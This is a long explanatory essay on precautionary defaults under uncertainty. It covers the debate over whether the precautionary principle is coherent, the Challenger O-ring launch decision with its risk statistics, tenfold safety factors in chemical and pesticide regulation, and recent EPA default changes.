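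The other theorem does without the clause and concerns a weaker version of the principle. When two options could end in equally bad catastrophes, this version tells people to prefer the safer one if the riskier one is sufficiently more likely to end that way and its chance of doing so is not negligible. Peterson shows that this conflicts with three requirements taken together. The first is that preferences must form a consistent ranking. The second is that nobody may prefer an option that never does better than another. The third is that, for any worsening of the ordinary prospects, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe must exactly make up for it. Boyer-Kassem illustrates the third requirement with a gamble that has equal chances of +10, +5, −5 and −10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 makes the gamble worse, and moving ten from −10 to −5 restores the balance.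 Roughly, the theorem works because such an exchange can make a riskier option exactly as good as a safer one, while the principle always favours the safer one.

Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic but rejects the premises. The theorem assumes that people can list the possible outcomes, but many supporters of the principle intend it for cases where they cannot, as with the first use of the chemicals that later damaged the ozone layer. He objects that requiring an exact exchange between catastrophes and ordinary losses begs the question, because the point of the principle is that no ordinary benefit makes up for a catastrophe. He notes that Peterson's version compares only the most likely catastrophe of each option, so it could favour an option with four separate 2% chances of disaster over one with a single 3% chance.

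Peterson and Boyer-Kassem exchanged further replies in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson 2017) and *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (Boyer-Kassem 2017). In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) has since proved more general versions of both theorems, which hold even when people cannot compare some of the probabilities or some of the outcomes. Boyer-Kassem had doubted that this extension was possible. Stewart also responds to the problem of outcomes that nobody can list, arguing that the principle has no interesting use unless people can at least provisionally describe what they fear. That seems right for safety parameters, since nobody can set a threshold against a harm they have not described.

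Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the principle is hard to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods, and that what people conclude from this will depend on their other commitments. Someone who holds that no benefit can justify a real chance of catastrophe can reject the trade-offs and keep the principle. The cost-ratio rule satisfies Peterson's requirements because it allows every trade-off, so anyone who adopts it must accept that a large enough benefit can justify some risk of catastrophe.

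## The Challenger launch: a default to proceed

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters, where rubber rings failed to seal. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch because nobody knew how well the rings sealed in the cold. Thiokol's managers withdrew that advice a few hours later. The main account of the decision is the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), which draws on testimony from most of the people involved.

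### How the joint sealed

Thiokol shipped each booster in segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. A steel lip on the upper segment fitted into a U-shaped slot around the rim of the lower one. Two O-rings, loops of rubber about 7 millimetres thick, closed the gap between lip and slot. The secondary ring backed up the primary, and putty was meant to keep burning gas away from both. At ignition, rising pressure in the booster had to push the primary ring into the gap.

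The same pressure bent the joint and widened the gap by up to 0.7 millimetres in about 0.6 seconds. Ideally, a ring would seal within the first 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, because otherwise gas could blow past it and burn it away. Warm rubber springs back quickly enough to follow the widening gap, but cold rubber may not. The Rogers Commission found that a compressed ring is five times as responsive at 75°F (24°C) as at 30°F (−1°C).

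Thiokol had seen this effect in bench tests in 1985, when it squeezed rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart about as fast as the joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. The tests left out the gas pressure that helps seal a real joint, so they could not show at what temperature a joint would fail.

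### What people knew on 27 January

The shuttle had flown 24 times. On seven of those flights, rings in these joints had been eroded or heated, or had let gas escape, though every shuttle had returned safely. On the coldest flight, in January 1985, the rings were at 53°F (12°C). Gas had passed the primary ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. But gas had also passed the rings in two joints on a flight at 75°F.

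Thiokol received a forecast of a 22°F low and about 26°F at the planned launch time of 9:38 a.m. NASA's launch rules set a minimum air temperature of 31°F, as its booster project manager Lawrence Mulloy told the Rogers Commission, but no minimum for the joints. By the time NASA launched, two hours late, the air had warmed to 36°F. The coldest part of the joint that failed was at 28°F, give or take 5 degrees.

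Some evidence favoured launching. In two tests at 30°F, a full-size ring had sealed, although in a test device rather than a real joint. Rings with 3.2 millimetres cut out of them had also sealed, while the deepest erosion of a primary ring in these joints on any flight was 1.3 millimetres. This suggested a generous margin against erosion, but the engineers feared that a cold ring would move too slowly to seal in the first place.

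### The teleconference

In a first call at 5:45 p.m. Florida time, Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until at least noon the next day. A larger call at 8:45 p.m. linked Thiokol's engineers in Utah with the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained why cold rings would be harder and slower to seal. Others on the call asked him to quantify his concern. He said he didn't have the data, but knew the change was "away from goodness". When someone mentioned the escaping gas on the 75°F flight, he replied that the colder flight had left much more soot. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended not launching until the rings were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight.

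Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, told Mulloy that he could not recommend a launch against this advice. Mulloy answered that the data did not change the existing case for flying. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation, but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy also asked that evening whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He later said people had taken the remark out of context, and that he was objecting to being given a new launch rule on the eve of a flight.

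At about 10:30 p.m., Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot, but gave up when nobody seemed to listen. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision.

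At 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, kept arguing for a delay after the call. The officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the dispute.

### The demand for proof of danger

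NASA's procedures normally placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to fly, since each contractor had to certify in writing that its equipment was ready. Hardy's refusal to overrule Thiokol was also fail-closed, because Thiokol's objection alone would have stopped the launch. The safeguard failed when Thiokol withdrew its objection.

Lund told the Rogers Commission that he had always had to show Marshall that the boosters were ready, but that on this evening he had to show they weren't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Boisjoly described the same reversal. But Hardy, of NASA, considered the discussion typical of those before a flight, and his colleague Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

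The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could never have proved that the seals would fail, because five of the six joints did not. Suppose an engineer knew that each joint had a one-in-six chance of failing. At least one joint would then fail on about two flights in three, but she still could not prove that the next flight would be one of them, so demanding proof of failure means accepting very large risks.

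A second dispute followed the same pattern the next morning. Thick ice had formed on the launch tower, and Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, said it could not assure NASA that launching was safe. One of its vice presidents thought serious damage unlikely but could not rule it out. The Commission wrote of this dispute that NASA appeared to require proof of danger. The ice played no part in the accident, so although a stricter default would have been correct for the rings, it would have led to a false alarm about the ice, judged by the outcome.

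### What the flight data show

On the night before the launch, managers compared temperatures only for flights with joint damage. Two joints were damaged at 53°F, two at 75°F, and one on each of five flights in between, so temperature seemed to make no difference. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

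*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) analysed the data statistically for 23 flights, leaving out one whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between the four coldest flights and the rest was chosen after the data had been seen.

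Dalal and colleagues treated each flight as six trials, one for each primary ring, and fitted a logistic model. If *p* is the probability of damage to a ring and *t* is its temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their fit was

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*.

Each degree of cooling therefore raises the odds of damage by about 12%. The following table gives the number of damaged rings the model predicts, with approximate 90% confidence intervals calculated from the same data:

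| Ring temperature | Expected damaged rings out of 6 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| 60°F | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| 53°F | 1.6 | 0.7 to 3.0 |
| 31°F | 4.9 | 1.4 to 5.9 |

The interval at 31°F covers almost every outcome from one damaged ring to six. Even this understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that the curve keeps its shape below 53°F. The flights covered a range of 28 degrees, and the prediction lies 22 degrees below it. The rubber might stiffen suddenly at some temperature below 53°F, or the effect of cold might level off, and no flight had been cold enough to show which.

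A damaged primary ring leads to catastrophe only if gas gets past it and the secondary ring then fails too. Dalal and colleagues accounted for these steps in all six joints and put the probability of catastrophic failure at 13% or more at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. When they allowed for uncertainty in the estimate at 31°F, its median was about 13% and its mean about 16%. The later steps are the weakest part of the calculation, because only one of these joints had ever come back with heat damage to its secondary ring.

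The flights also differed in leak-test pressure, not just temperature. From the tenth flight on, technicians tested these joints at a higher pressure, which could blow holes in the putty and let hot gas reach the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had damage, compared with six of the next 15. All four cold flights belong to the later group, so the leak test might explain some of their damage. But temperature still makes a difference within that group, where all four cold flights had damage and only two of the 11 warmer ones did.

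### The cost of waiting

The cost-ratio rule needs a small change here, because launching on a warmer day was also risky. Waiting would have reduced the probability of disaster from about 13% to 2%, so it was worthwhile if the delay did less than 11% as much harm as an accident. The accident killed seven people, destroyed an orbiter and, as it turned out, stopped shuttle flights for 32 months.

A short delay cost far less than a ninth of this loss. NASA had already postponed the launch on 27 January because of crosswinds, so it was used to accepting a day's delay when a written rule required one. The conclusion also holds if the risk estimate is far off. If the risk at 31°F had been only 4%, waiting would still have been worthwhile at any cost below a fiftieth of the loss.

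Mulloy's worry about April concerned the delays that a permanent limit would cause. A minimum of 53°F might have delayed many winter launches, though it would not have delayed any of the 24 earlier flights, which included launches in January and February. The program would probably have lost some launch days each winter.

Even a limit of 53°F may have been too lenient. It was the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had survived, and that flight had some of the worst damage. If every flight had a 2% risk of disaster, a fleet would have a 38% chance of losing a shuttle within 24 flights. When the alternative is to cancel the flight, the cost-ratio rule permits a 2% risk only if cancelling would cost at least 1/49 as much as an accident. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, had told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. The Rogers Commission noted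 that management had never recommended a redesign or called for grounding the shuttle.

### Competing explanations of the decision

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Over several years, engineers and managers had accepted increasing damage to the O-rings, each time with an analysis that made it seem reasonable. She called this the normalization of deviance.

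Much of the evidence before the Rogers Commission fits Vaughan's account. The designers had expected no damage to the rings, and after each new kind of damage NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable. In July 1985, after a secondary ring eroded in a different joint, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to block flights until someone resolved the problem. He then waived it for every flight, and his superiors did not know it existed. NASA therefore had a strict default on paper. Vaughan's account supports such defaults, but it also suggests they need protection from the people who apply them. A safe return is weak evidence for relaxing a limit, because a shuttle with a 13% chance of disaster would still return safely 87% of the time.

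Others defend the managers, arguing that Thiokol's charts did not show a clear temperature effect. Thiokol could not explain the damage at 75°F or quantify its concern, and a year earlier it had called the risk acceptable even after noting the effect of cold. McDonald, who opposed the launch, testified that he could see why NASA questioned the 53°F limit. Edward Tufte, an expert on statistical graphics, argued in 1997 that a chart of all the flights would have shown the danger clearly. Boisjoly and several co-authors replied in 2002 that the engineers did not have the temperatures for all of those flights that evening.

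NASA made little use of such analysis. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis contributed to the accident, and quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything". The weakness of the charts may excuse the managers for doubting that cold was dangerous, but it does not justify launching, because a strict default is meant for cases where the evidence is inconclusive.

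Hindsight is a more serious problem for the argument. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission's verdict as a failure to prevent a predictable accident. But the Commission already knew which of many worries had mattered, and so did Dalal and colleagues when they chose to study temperature. A rule that stopped every launch when an engineer had an unquantified concern would also have stopped this one because of the ice, and might have kept the shuttle on the ground most of the time. NASA also could not always have stayed within its experience, since the first shuttle flight had no earlier flights to rely on.

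A narrower rule avoids most of this problem. Since 1982, NASA had classified the joint as a part that had no reliable backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The forecast was far below the temperature of any previous flight, and bench tests had shown that cold slowed the rings' response. The shuttle could wait safely on the pad, but its boosters could not be shut down once lit. Everyone on the call could have known these facts before the launch. Together they justified a delay until the weather warmed or tests of a full joint at the forecast temperature showed that it would seal.

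NASA did not fly the shuttle again until September 1988. The redesigned joints had a third O-ring, an extra lip that limited how far the gap could open, and heaters to keep the rings warm in cold weather.

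## Tenfold safety factors for chemicals

Regulators usually have to limit people's exposure to a chemical without knowing what dose would harm them, because they can't deliberately give people harmful doses to find out. They start from a dose that did no visible harm to animals and divide it by ten for each important thing they don't know. Chemical regulators have had a rule for missing knowledge since the 1950s, whereas NASA had no settled rule for a launch colder than any before it. In 1996 the US Congress made a version of the chemical rule law for pesticides in food. Critics dispute the size of the factors and the practice of multiplying them together.

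### From an animal test to a human dose

Toxicologists give groups of animals different daily doses of a chemical and compare them with an untreated group. The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is the highest tested dose at which they detect no harm. A regulator divides it by a series of factors:

tolerable daily dose = NOAEL ÷ (factor 1 × factor 2 × …).

One standard factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the test animals, and a second allows for some people being more sensitive than most. The combined hundredfold margin dates from 1954, according to *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor* (Naidenko, 2020). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls the divisors "uncertainty factors" and the dose obtained by dividing by them a "reference dose", because it wanted less value-laden terms than "safety factor" and "acceptable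 daily intake". Drug developers also use a NOAEL when they choose the first dose for human volunteers.

Suppose rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day (mg/kg), and the regulator has every standard study. The tolerable dose is 50 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.5 mg/kg, or 5 milligrams a day for a child who weighs 10 kilograms. Now suppose nobody has studied whether the chemical harms the offspring of exposed animals. The regulator adds another factor of ten, and the dose falls to 0.05 mg/kg. If the gap seems less serious, she may use 3 instead, which gives 0.17 mg/kg. (Regulators treat 3 as half of a tenfold factor, because two factors of about 3.16 multiply to 10.)

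If the manufacturer then runs the missing study and finds no harm to offspring at 50 mg/kg, the limit returns to 0.5 mg/kg. If the study finds harm at every tested dose above 2 mg/kg, the limit becomes 2 ÷ 100 = 0.02 mg/kg, so even the stricter provisional limit was too high.

A Columbia University teaching slide lists five possible tenfold factors, including one for studies that were too short and one for studies that found harm even at the lowest dose, which leaves no NOAEL to start from. If all five applied to a starting dose of 50 mg/kg, the limit would be 0.0005 mg/kg.

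The NOAEL is itself a rough number. If researchers test only 5, 50 and 500 mg/kg and see harm only at 500, the NOAEL is 50, but harm might begin at 60 or at 450. The NOAEL also depends on how many animals they used. If 50 mg/kg harms one animal in ten, a group of 10 has a 35% chance of showing no harm, and a group of 50 has a 0.5% chance. A small study therefore tends to produce a higher NOAEL and a looser limit, whereas a fail-closed rule should set a stricter limit when there is less data. The standard factors don't correct this, because they don't vary with the size of the study.

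The benchmark dose method, on which EPA issued technical guidance in 2012, avoids the problem. Analysts fit a curve to the results at all doses, estimate the dose that would harm a chosen share of the animals, such as 10%, and start from the lower confidence limit of that estimate. Using fewer animals widens the confidence interval, which lowers the starting dose.

### The children's factor in US pesticide law

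The Delaney Clause, a 1958 law, banned cancer-causing additives from processed food, however small the risk. In 1988 EPA tried to ease restrictions on several pesticides whose cancer risk it considered negligible, but the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued and won. Also in 1988, Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to study children's vulnerability to pesticides, and its 1993 report recommended that regulators account for it. *Two Decades of Enhancing Children's Environmental Health Protection* describes the law that followed as a compromise between public concern for children and the industry's complaint that the Delaney Clause was inflexible.

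That law, the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, requires a reasonable certainty that pesticide residues will do no harm. For infants and children, it adds a tenfold margin to account for possible harm before and after birth and for gaps in toxicity and exposure data. EPA may use a different margin "only if, on the basis of reliable data, such margin will be safe". In the example above, the limit would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 mg/kg until someone supplied such data.

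The Act therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a looser limit. Unlike the Delaney Clause, it also specifies what kind of evidence would relax the limit. The margin can also increase, since EPA considered factors above ten as an option in its 2002 guidance. The Act gave EPA ten years to apply the new standard to every existing residue limit, and EPA now re-evaluates each pesticide every 15 years.

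A children's factor of 1 adds no extra margin, but EPA may still have accounted for children. EPA's *Determination of the Appropriate FQPA Safety Factor(s) in Assessing Pesticide Tolerances* explains that the ordinary calculation can often address the concern. For example, EPA can start from a dose that did no harm to young animals and use the ordinary factors for missing studies.

### How often EPA has applied it

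EPA has usually reduced or removed the children's factor. Naidenko collects earlier counts by Consumers Union (a consumer group), the National Research Council (which advises the US government) and the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), and adds her own. Two of the counts include organophosphates, insecticides that attack the nervous system.

| Count | Decisions covered | Any extra factor | Full tenfold factor |
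|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers Union, 2001 | 82 on organophosphates | – | 13 (16%) |
| National Research Council, 2006 | 59 pesticides | 11 (19%) | 5 (8%) |
| Government Accountability Office, 2013 | Decisions from 1996 to 2012 | – | 22% |
| Naidenko, 2020 | 41 other pesticides, long-term exposure through food | 5 (12%) | 3 (7%) |
| Naidenko, 2020 | 12 organophosphates | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) |

Naidenko, who works for the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, considers the low figures a missed opportunity to protect children. That can't be inferred from the counts alone, because a rule that relaxes when data arrive should produce many factors of 1 if companies supply the data. EPA's stated reasons for keeping a factor on food exposure also fit the Act. For five of the seven pesticides, the studies had not found a harmless dose. One of the other two raised an unresolved question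 about the thyroid, and the other lacked a study.

Other evidence supports Naidenko. The National Research Council noted that the five pesticides it counted as having a tenfold factor had caused severe harm in laboratory animals, such as multiple malformations and fetal death. If EPA kept the full factor only after seeing such harm, it was requiring evidence of danger, as NASA did on the eve of the Challenger launch, instead of the evidence of safety that the Act requires. In 1998 EPA scientists recommended a tenfold factor for tebuconazole, a fungicide that affected the developing brain in animals at every dose tested. EPA cut the factor to 3 in 2008 and kept it there in 2018. It justified the cut by citing an analysis it had not published, so outsiders cannot check whether that analysis counts as reliable data.

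In 2015, EPA proposed a tenfold safety factor for organophosphates as a group, but in 2017 it removed the factor for chlorpyrifos, the most heavily used of them.

The Act lets outsiders challenge such decisions, but with limited effect. NRDC objected to the residue limits for two pesticides, acetamiprid and mepiquat, and a federal appeals court told EPA to explain its choice of children's factor more fully. In *Acetamiprid, Mepiquat; Order Denying NRDC's Objections on Remand*, EPA explained its choice and rejected the objections again.

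The Act still led to restrictions on organophosphates, according to Naidenko, and use of these pesticides in the United States fell by 70% between 2000 and 2012.

### The pyrethroid decision

EPA's treatment of the pyrethroids, a large family of synthetic insecticides, shows how regulators can use evidence to remove the tenfold factor in stages. EPA divides the factor into two parts of about 3 each. One part covers the possibility that more of the chemical reaches a child's nerves because the child's body absorbs more of it or clears it more slowly. The other covers the possibility that a child's nerves react more strongly to the same amount.

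According to the National Law Review's *EPA Reevaluates and Reduces the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethroids*, EPA decided in 2011 that it understood how pyrethroids affect nerves well enough to drop the part of the tenfold children's factor that covered stronger reactions. It kept the factor of 3 for absorption and clearance. In its *2019 Evaluation of the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethroids*, EPA reviewed new data and concluded that a total factor of 1 would protect children. For a pyrethroid with an ordinary limit of 0.5 mg/kg, the children's limit would have been 0.05 mg/kg with the full factor, 0.17 mg/kg after the 2011 decision and 0.5 mg/kg after the 2019 decision.

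This is close to how a strict default ought to work. EPA split one large unknown into two questions that researchers could study, and relaxed the limit each time it accepted an answer. But the decision applies to the whole pyrethroid family, so if EPA has misjudged how children's bodies handle these chemicals, the limits for many insecticides are too loose.

### What happens when cautious factors multiply

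A tenfold factor is meant to be cautious, meaning larger than most chemicals need. Multiplying several such factors gives a result more cautious than any one of them.

Suppose the divisor that a chemical really needs for each gap in knowledge follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Let σ be the standard deviation of that logarithm, the same for every gap, and let the gaps be independent. The 95th percentile for one gap is e^(1.645σ) times the median. Multiplying the 95th percentiles for *n* gaps therefore puts the logarithm of the product 1.645*n*σ above its median. But the standard deviation of that logarithm is only σ√*n*, because a chemical that needs a large divisor for one gap will often need a small one for another. The product of the cautious values thus lies

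1.645*n*σ ÷ (σ√*n*) = 1.645√*n*

standard deviations above the median. The last two columns of the table assume that each gap has a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 10.

| Gaps | Percentile reached by multiplying | Total divisor from multiplying tens | Total divisor needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 99th | 100 | 26 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1,000 | 54 |
| 4 | 99.95th | 10,000 | 100 |

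If a regulator applies a tenfold factor for each of four gaps in knowledge, she divides by 10,000. A divisor of 100 would give her the 95% confidence she wants, so the limit is 100 times stricter than she intended. Limits for different chemicals are also no longer comparable, because poorly studied chemicals get a higher level of protection as well as a wider margin.

These figures assume that the gaps are independent. If the chemicals that are unusually toxic to people compared with rats are also the ones to which people's sensitivity varies most, the large divisors tend to occur together. With perfect correlation, multiplying the 95th percentiles gives the 95th percentile of the product. The figures also assume that ten is really the 95th percentile. If ten covers only 80% of chemicals for each gap, two factors of ten together cover about 88%, so multiplying the factors may partly make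 up for each being too small.

### The dispute over cautious estimates

The best-known arguments about compounding concern cancer. US agencies have generally assumed that even the smallest dose of a carcinogen carries some risk, so they have no harmless dose to divide by a safety factor. Instead, they estimate the risk at high doses and extrapolate to low ones, choosing a cautious assumption at each step.

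In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that this practice can make people less safe. If a risk estimate is the product of five independent factors, each set at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times the expected risk. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried two possible values for each of three factors, and the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Standard practice would have been to use the highest.

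Unequal exaggeration can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but an agency overestimates A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the agency bans B and people switch to A, the ban increases the harm. Always using the most sensitive species has a similar effect. Testing another species can only raise the risk estimate, so the best-studied chemicals look worse.

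Nichols and Zeckhauser's main example is EPA's 1985 decision to reduce the lead in petrol. Critics feared that the change would increase benzene, a carcinogen. EPA had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to more than 1,000 times the usual concentration. Its estimate of heart disease from lead counted only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data covered them. Comparing a cautious estimate for benzene with a partial one for lead could have blocked a measure that might prevent 5,000 deaths a year. The measure went ahead partly because even the cautious estimate for benzene from service stations was below four cases a year.

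Nichols and Zeckhauser propose that regulators use the average risk instead. If scientists put a 90% chance on a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance on 1 in 10,000, the average is about 2 in 100,000. Policymakers who particularly dread cancer can spend more to prevent each case without inflating the estimated number of cases.

In *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, Finkel (1994) defended cautious assumptions as a member of a National Research Council committee on EPA's methods. He wanted EPA to consider only the models that knowledgeable scientists find plausible, and to use the one that gives the highest risk estimate. He compared this to a traveller who doesn't know whether there will be a long queue at the airport but leaves time for one, because missing the flight is much worse than waiting at the gate.

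Finkel also answers the objection about compounding mathematically. When an estimate is very uncertain, a few very high possible values pull up its average. If one standard deviation on the log scale puts a lognormal quantity 25 times above or below its median, its average is almost as high as its 95th percentile. With still more uncertainty, the 95th percentile falls below the average, and multiplying several such percentiles gives a result that isn't cautious.

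This reply is sound for some cancer estimates. Finkel cites a finding that sampling error alone can leave a chemical's cancer potency uncertain across five orders of magnitude, at 90% confidence. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the standard deviation is about a factor of 33. The reply is much weaker for tenfold safety factors. If the median is 1 and the 95th percentile is 10, the standard deviation is only about a factor of 4 and the average is about 2.7. Multiplying three tens then gives 1,000, which is about 53 times the average of the product.

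Two other committee members, Roger McClellan and Warner North, replied in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. McClellan had been president of the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology, and Barnard, McClellan and Morgan (2001) later wrote that default assumptions "originated in unusual conditions" in the early 1970s. McClellan and North agreed that EPA should start from cautious assumptions when it lacks data on a chemical, but they objected to using caution as the test for replacing those assumptions. They argued that this would make it too hard for new science to change the assumptions and would discourage companies from paying for research.

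McClellan and North offered formaldehyde as an example. EPA's default method gave an upper bound of 1.6% on the cancer risk from breathing it at one part per million. Using measurements of how much formaldehyde reached the DNA of rats lowered that bound to 0.28%, and using measurements in monkeys lowered it to 0.033%, about a fiftieth of the original. They considered the newer estimates far more plausible than the default.

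They would also give decision-makers the range of possible risks and their probabilities. They wrote that Finkel's traveller would rather hear that the drive normally takes 30 minutes and has a 20% chance of taking 10 to 30 minutes longer. Finkel answered that he also wanted a full account of uncertainty and had never proposed reducing everything to one number.

When both the cautious default and a model that estimates lower risk remain plausible, McClellan and North would present both to the decision-maker. Finkel would keep the default until scientists generally agreed that it was no longer plausible. He argued that more money goes into finding reasons to lower risk estimates than to raise them, so a cautious default makes use of research people are already motivated to do. He acknowledged that consensus can be mistaken. The committee could not agree and recommended neither principle.

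The 1996 Act is closer to Finkel's position, since it allows a looser margin only if that margin is safe, not merely if it reflects the most likely value. By his standard, EPA should not have relaxed the factor for tebuconazole based on an unpublished analysis.

Nichols and Zeckhauser are right that average risk is the better guide for choosing between two chemicals, as it was for the two boilers. Finkel partly concedes this by suggesting central estimates for ranking risks. Setting a dose limit is more like choosing the height of the flood wall, so uncertainty can justify a wide margin. But the regulator should choose that margin once, for the total uncertainty, because multiplying separate cautious factors results in a level of protection that nobody chose.

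### Are the factors too large or too small?

Nobody can say how protective the standard factors are as a whole, because their designers never stated what they should achieve. In slides on probabilistic risk assessment, Chiu (2020) points out that regulators assume the factors are cautious without knowing by how much, or what fraction of the population they protect.

Some evidence suggests that a single tenfold factor is too small. Naidenko cites research and a 2009 National Research Council report indicating that people's sensitivity can differ by more than tenfold. The children's factor can compensate for this in infants, but sensitive adults have only the standard factor. Finkel adds that if sensitive people are known to exist, the regulator is deciding whom to protect, which isn't really a problem of uncertainty.

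The evidence that estimates are too high comes mostly from cancer assessments. For example, EPA's early figure for benzene emissions from one type of chemical plant was about five times its final figure. Finkel replies that comparisons with human data, where they exist, suggest that the overall estimates are not markedly exaggerated. That conclusion doesn't apply to tenfold factors, which regulators use for other kinds of harm.

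Researchers can test the factor for missing studies more directly by using chemicals that have every study. TERA (2005), a report on a meeting of toxicologists, describes a project that compared the NOAELs from five main types of study across chemicals in two government databases. If leaving out one type of study seldom raised the lowest NOAEL more than threefold, a factor of 10 would usually be excessive. This kind of check would calibrate the factor, at least for new chemicals that resemble the old ones.

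### Replacing fixed factors with distributions

In 2014 the World Health Organization's chemical safety programme published a method that replaces each fixed factor with a probability distribution and combines the distributions. Regulators first have to decide how large an effect matters, what fraction of people may experience it and how confident they want to be.

Suppose again that the starting dose is 50 mg/kg. The best estimate is that people are as sensitive as rats, and the regulator is 95% sure that they are no more than 10 times as sensitive. To protect all but the most sensitive 1% of people, she needs a further divisor, for which the median is 5 and the 95th percentile 25. If the two are independent and lognormal, the median of their product is 5 and its 95th percentile is

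5 × 10^√(1² + 0.699²) ≈ 83,

where 1 and 0.699 are the base-10 logarithms of 10 and 5, the ratios of each 95th percentile to its median. She can be 95% confident that 50 ÷ 83 = 0.6 mg/kg protects 99% of people. The traditional limit of 0.5 mg/kg gives about 96% confidence.

Suppose a study is missing, and the divisor for this gap has a median of 2 and a 95th percentile of 10. The total divisor for 95% confidence rises to about 255, and the limit falls to 0.2 mg/kg, a third of its previous value. An additional tenfold factor would instead cut the limit to a tenth. If she ignored the gap and kept 0.5 mg/kg, her confidence would fall from 96% to 88%. With the additional tenfold factor, it would be 99%.

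The method keeps the useful part of the old rule, which is that missing knowledge tightens the limit and new evidence relaxes it. It also shows which study would relax the limit most. But someone has to supply the distributions, usually from data on other chemicals, and experts tend to make them too narrow. The method also makes politically awkward choices explicit. In a country of 300 million people, protecting 99% leaves 3 million unprotected. The fixed factors also leave some people unprotected, though the number is unknown.

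### Changes to EPA's defaults in 2025 and 2026

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers industrial chemicals, EPA has recently been changing several other defaults, mainly those about how much of a chemical reaches people. These changes do not alter the children's factor for pesticides.

In November 2025 EPA published the values it assumes when the maker of a new chemical doesn't supply details such as how much residue stays in equipment before cleaning. It invited companies to send better data. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell welcomed the list but complained that EPA had not explained what evidence would be enough to replace a default, according to Mondaq's *EPA Publishes Default Values Used In New Chemical Risk Assessments Under TSCA*. Without that explanation, a company can't tell whether a study is worth paying for.

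EPA has also moved to change its assumption that workers wear no masks, gloves or other protective equipment. In September 2025 it proposed rules that would let it assume workers use proper equipment in most circumstances, according to Mondaq's *EPA To Revise TSCA Risk Evaluation Framework For Existing Chemicals In 2026*. On 15 September 2026, a federal appeals court struck down EPA's 2024 restrictions on the solvent methylene chloride, Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments For October 2026* (2026) reports. Among other things, the court rejected the assumption that workers go unprotected where the record indicates otherwise. EPA sent its final rules to the White House for review on 4 November, according to Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026).

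The court's position on protective equipment is compatible with a strict default, since a default should give way to evidence. EPA's proposal goes further because it would usually assume protection even without evidence about a particular workplace. That assumption could miss dangers to workers whose employers provide no equipment, although the old one caused false alarms for well-run factories.

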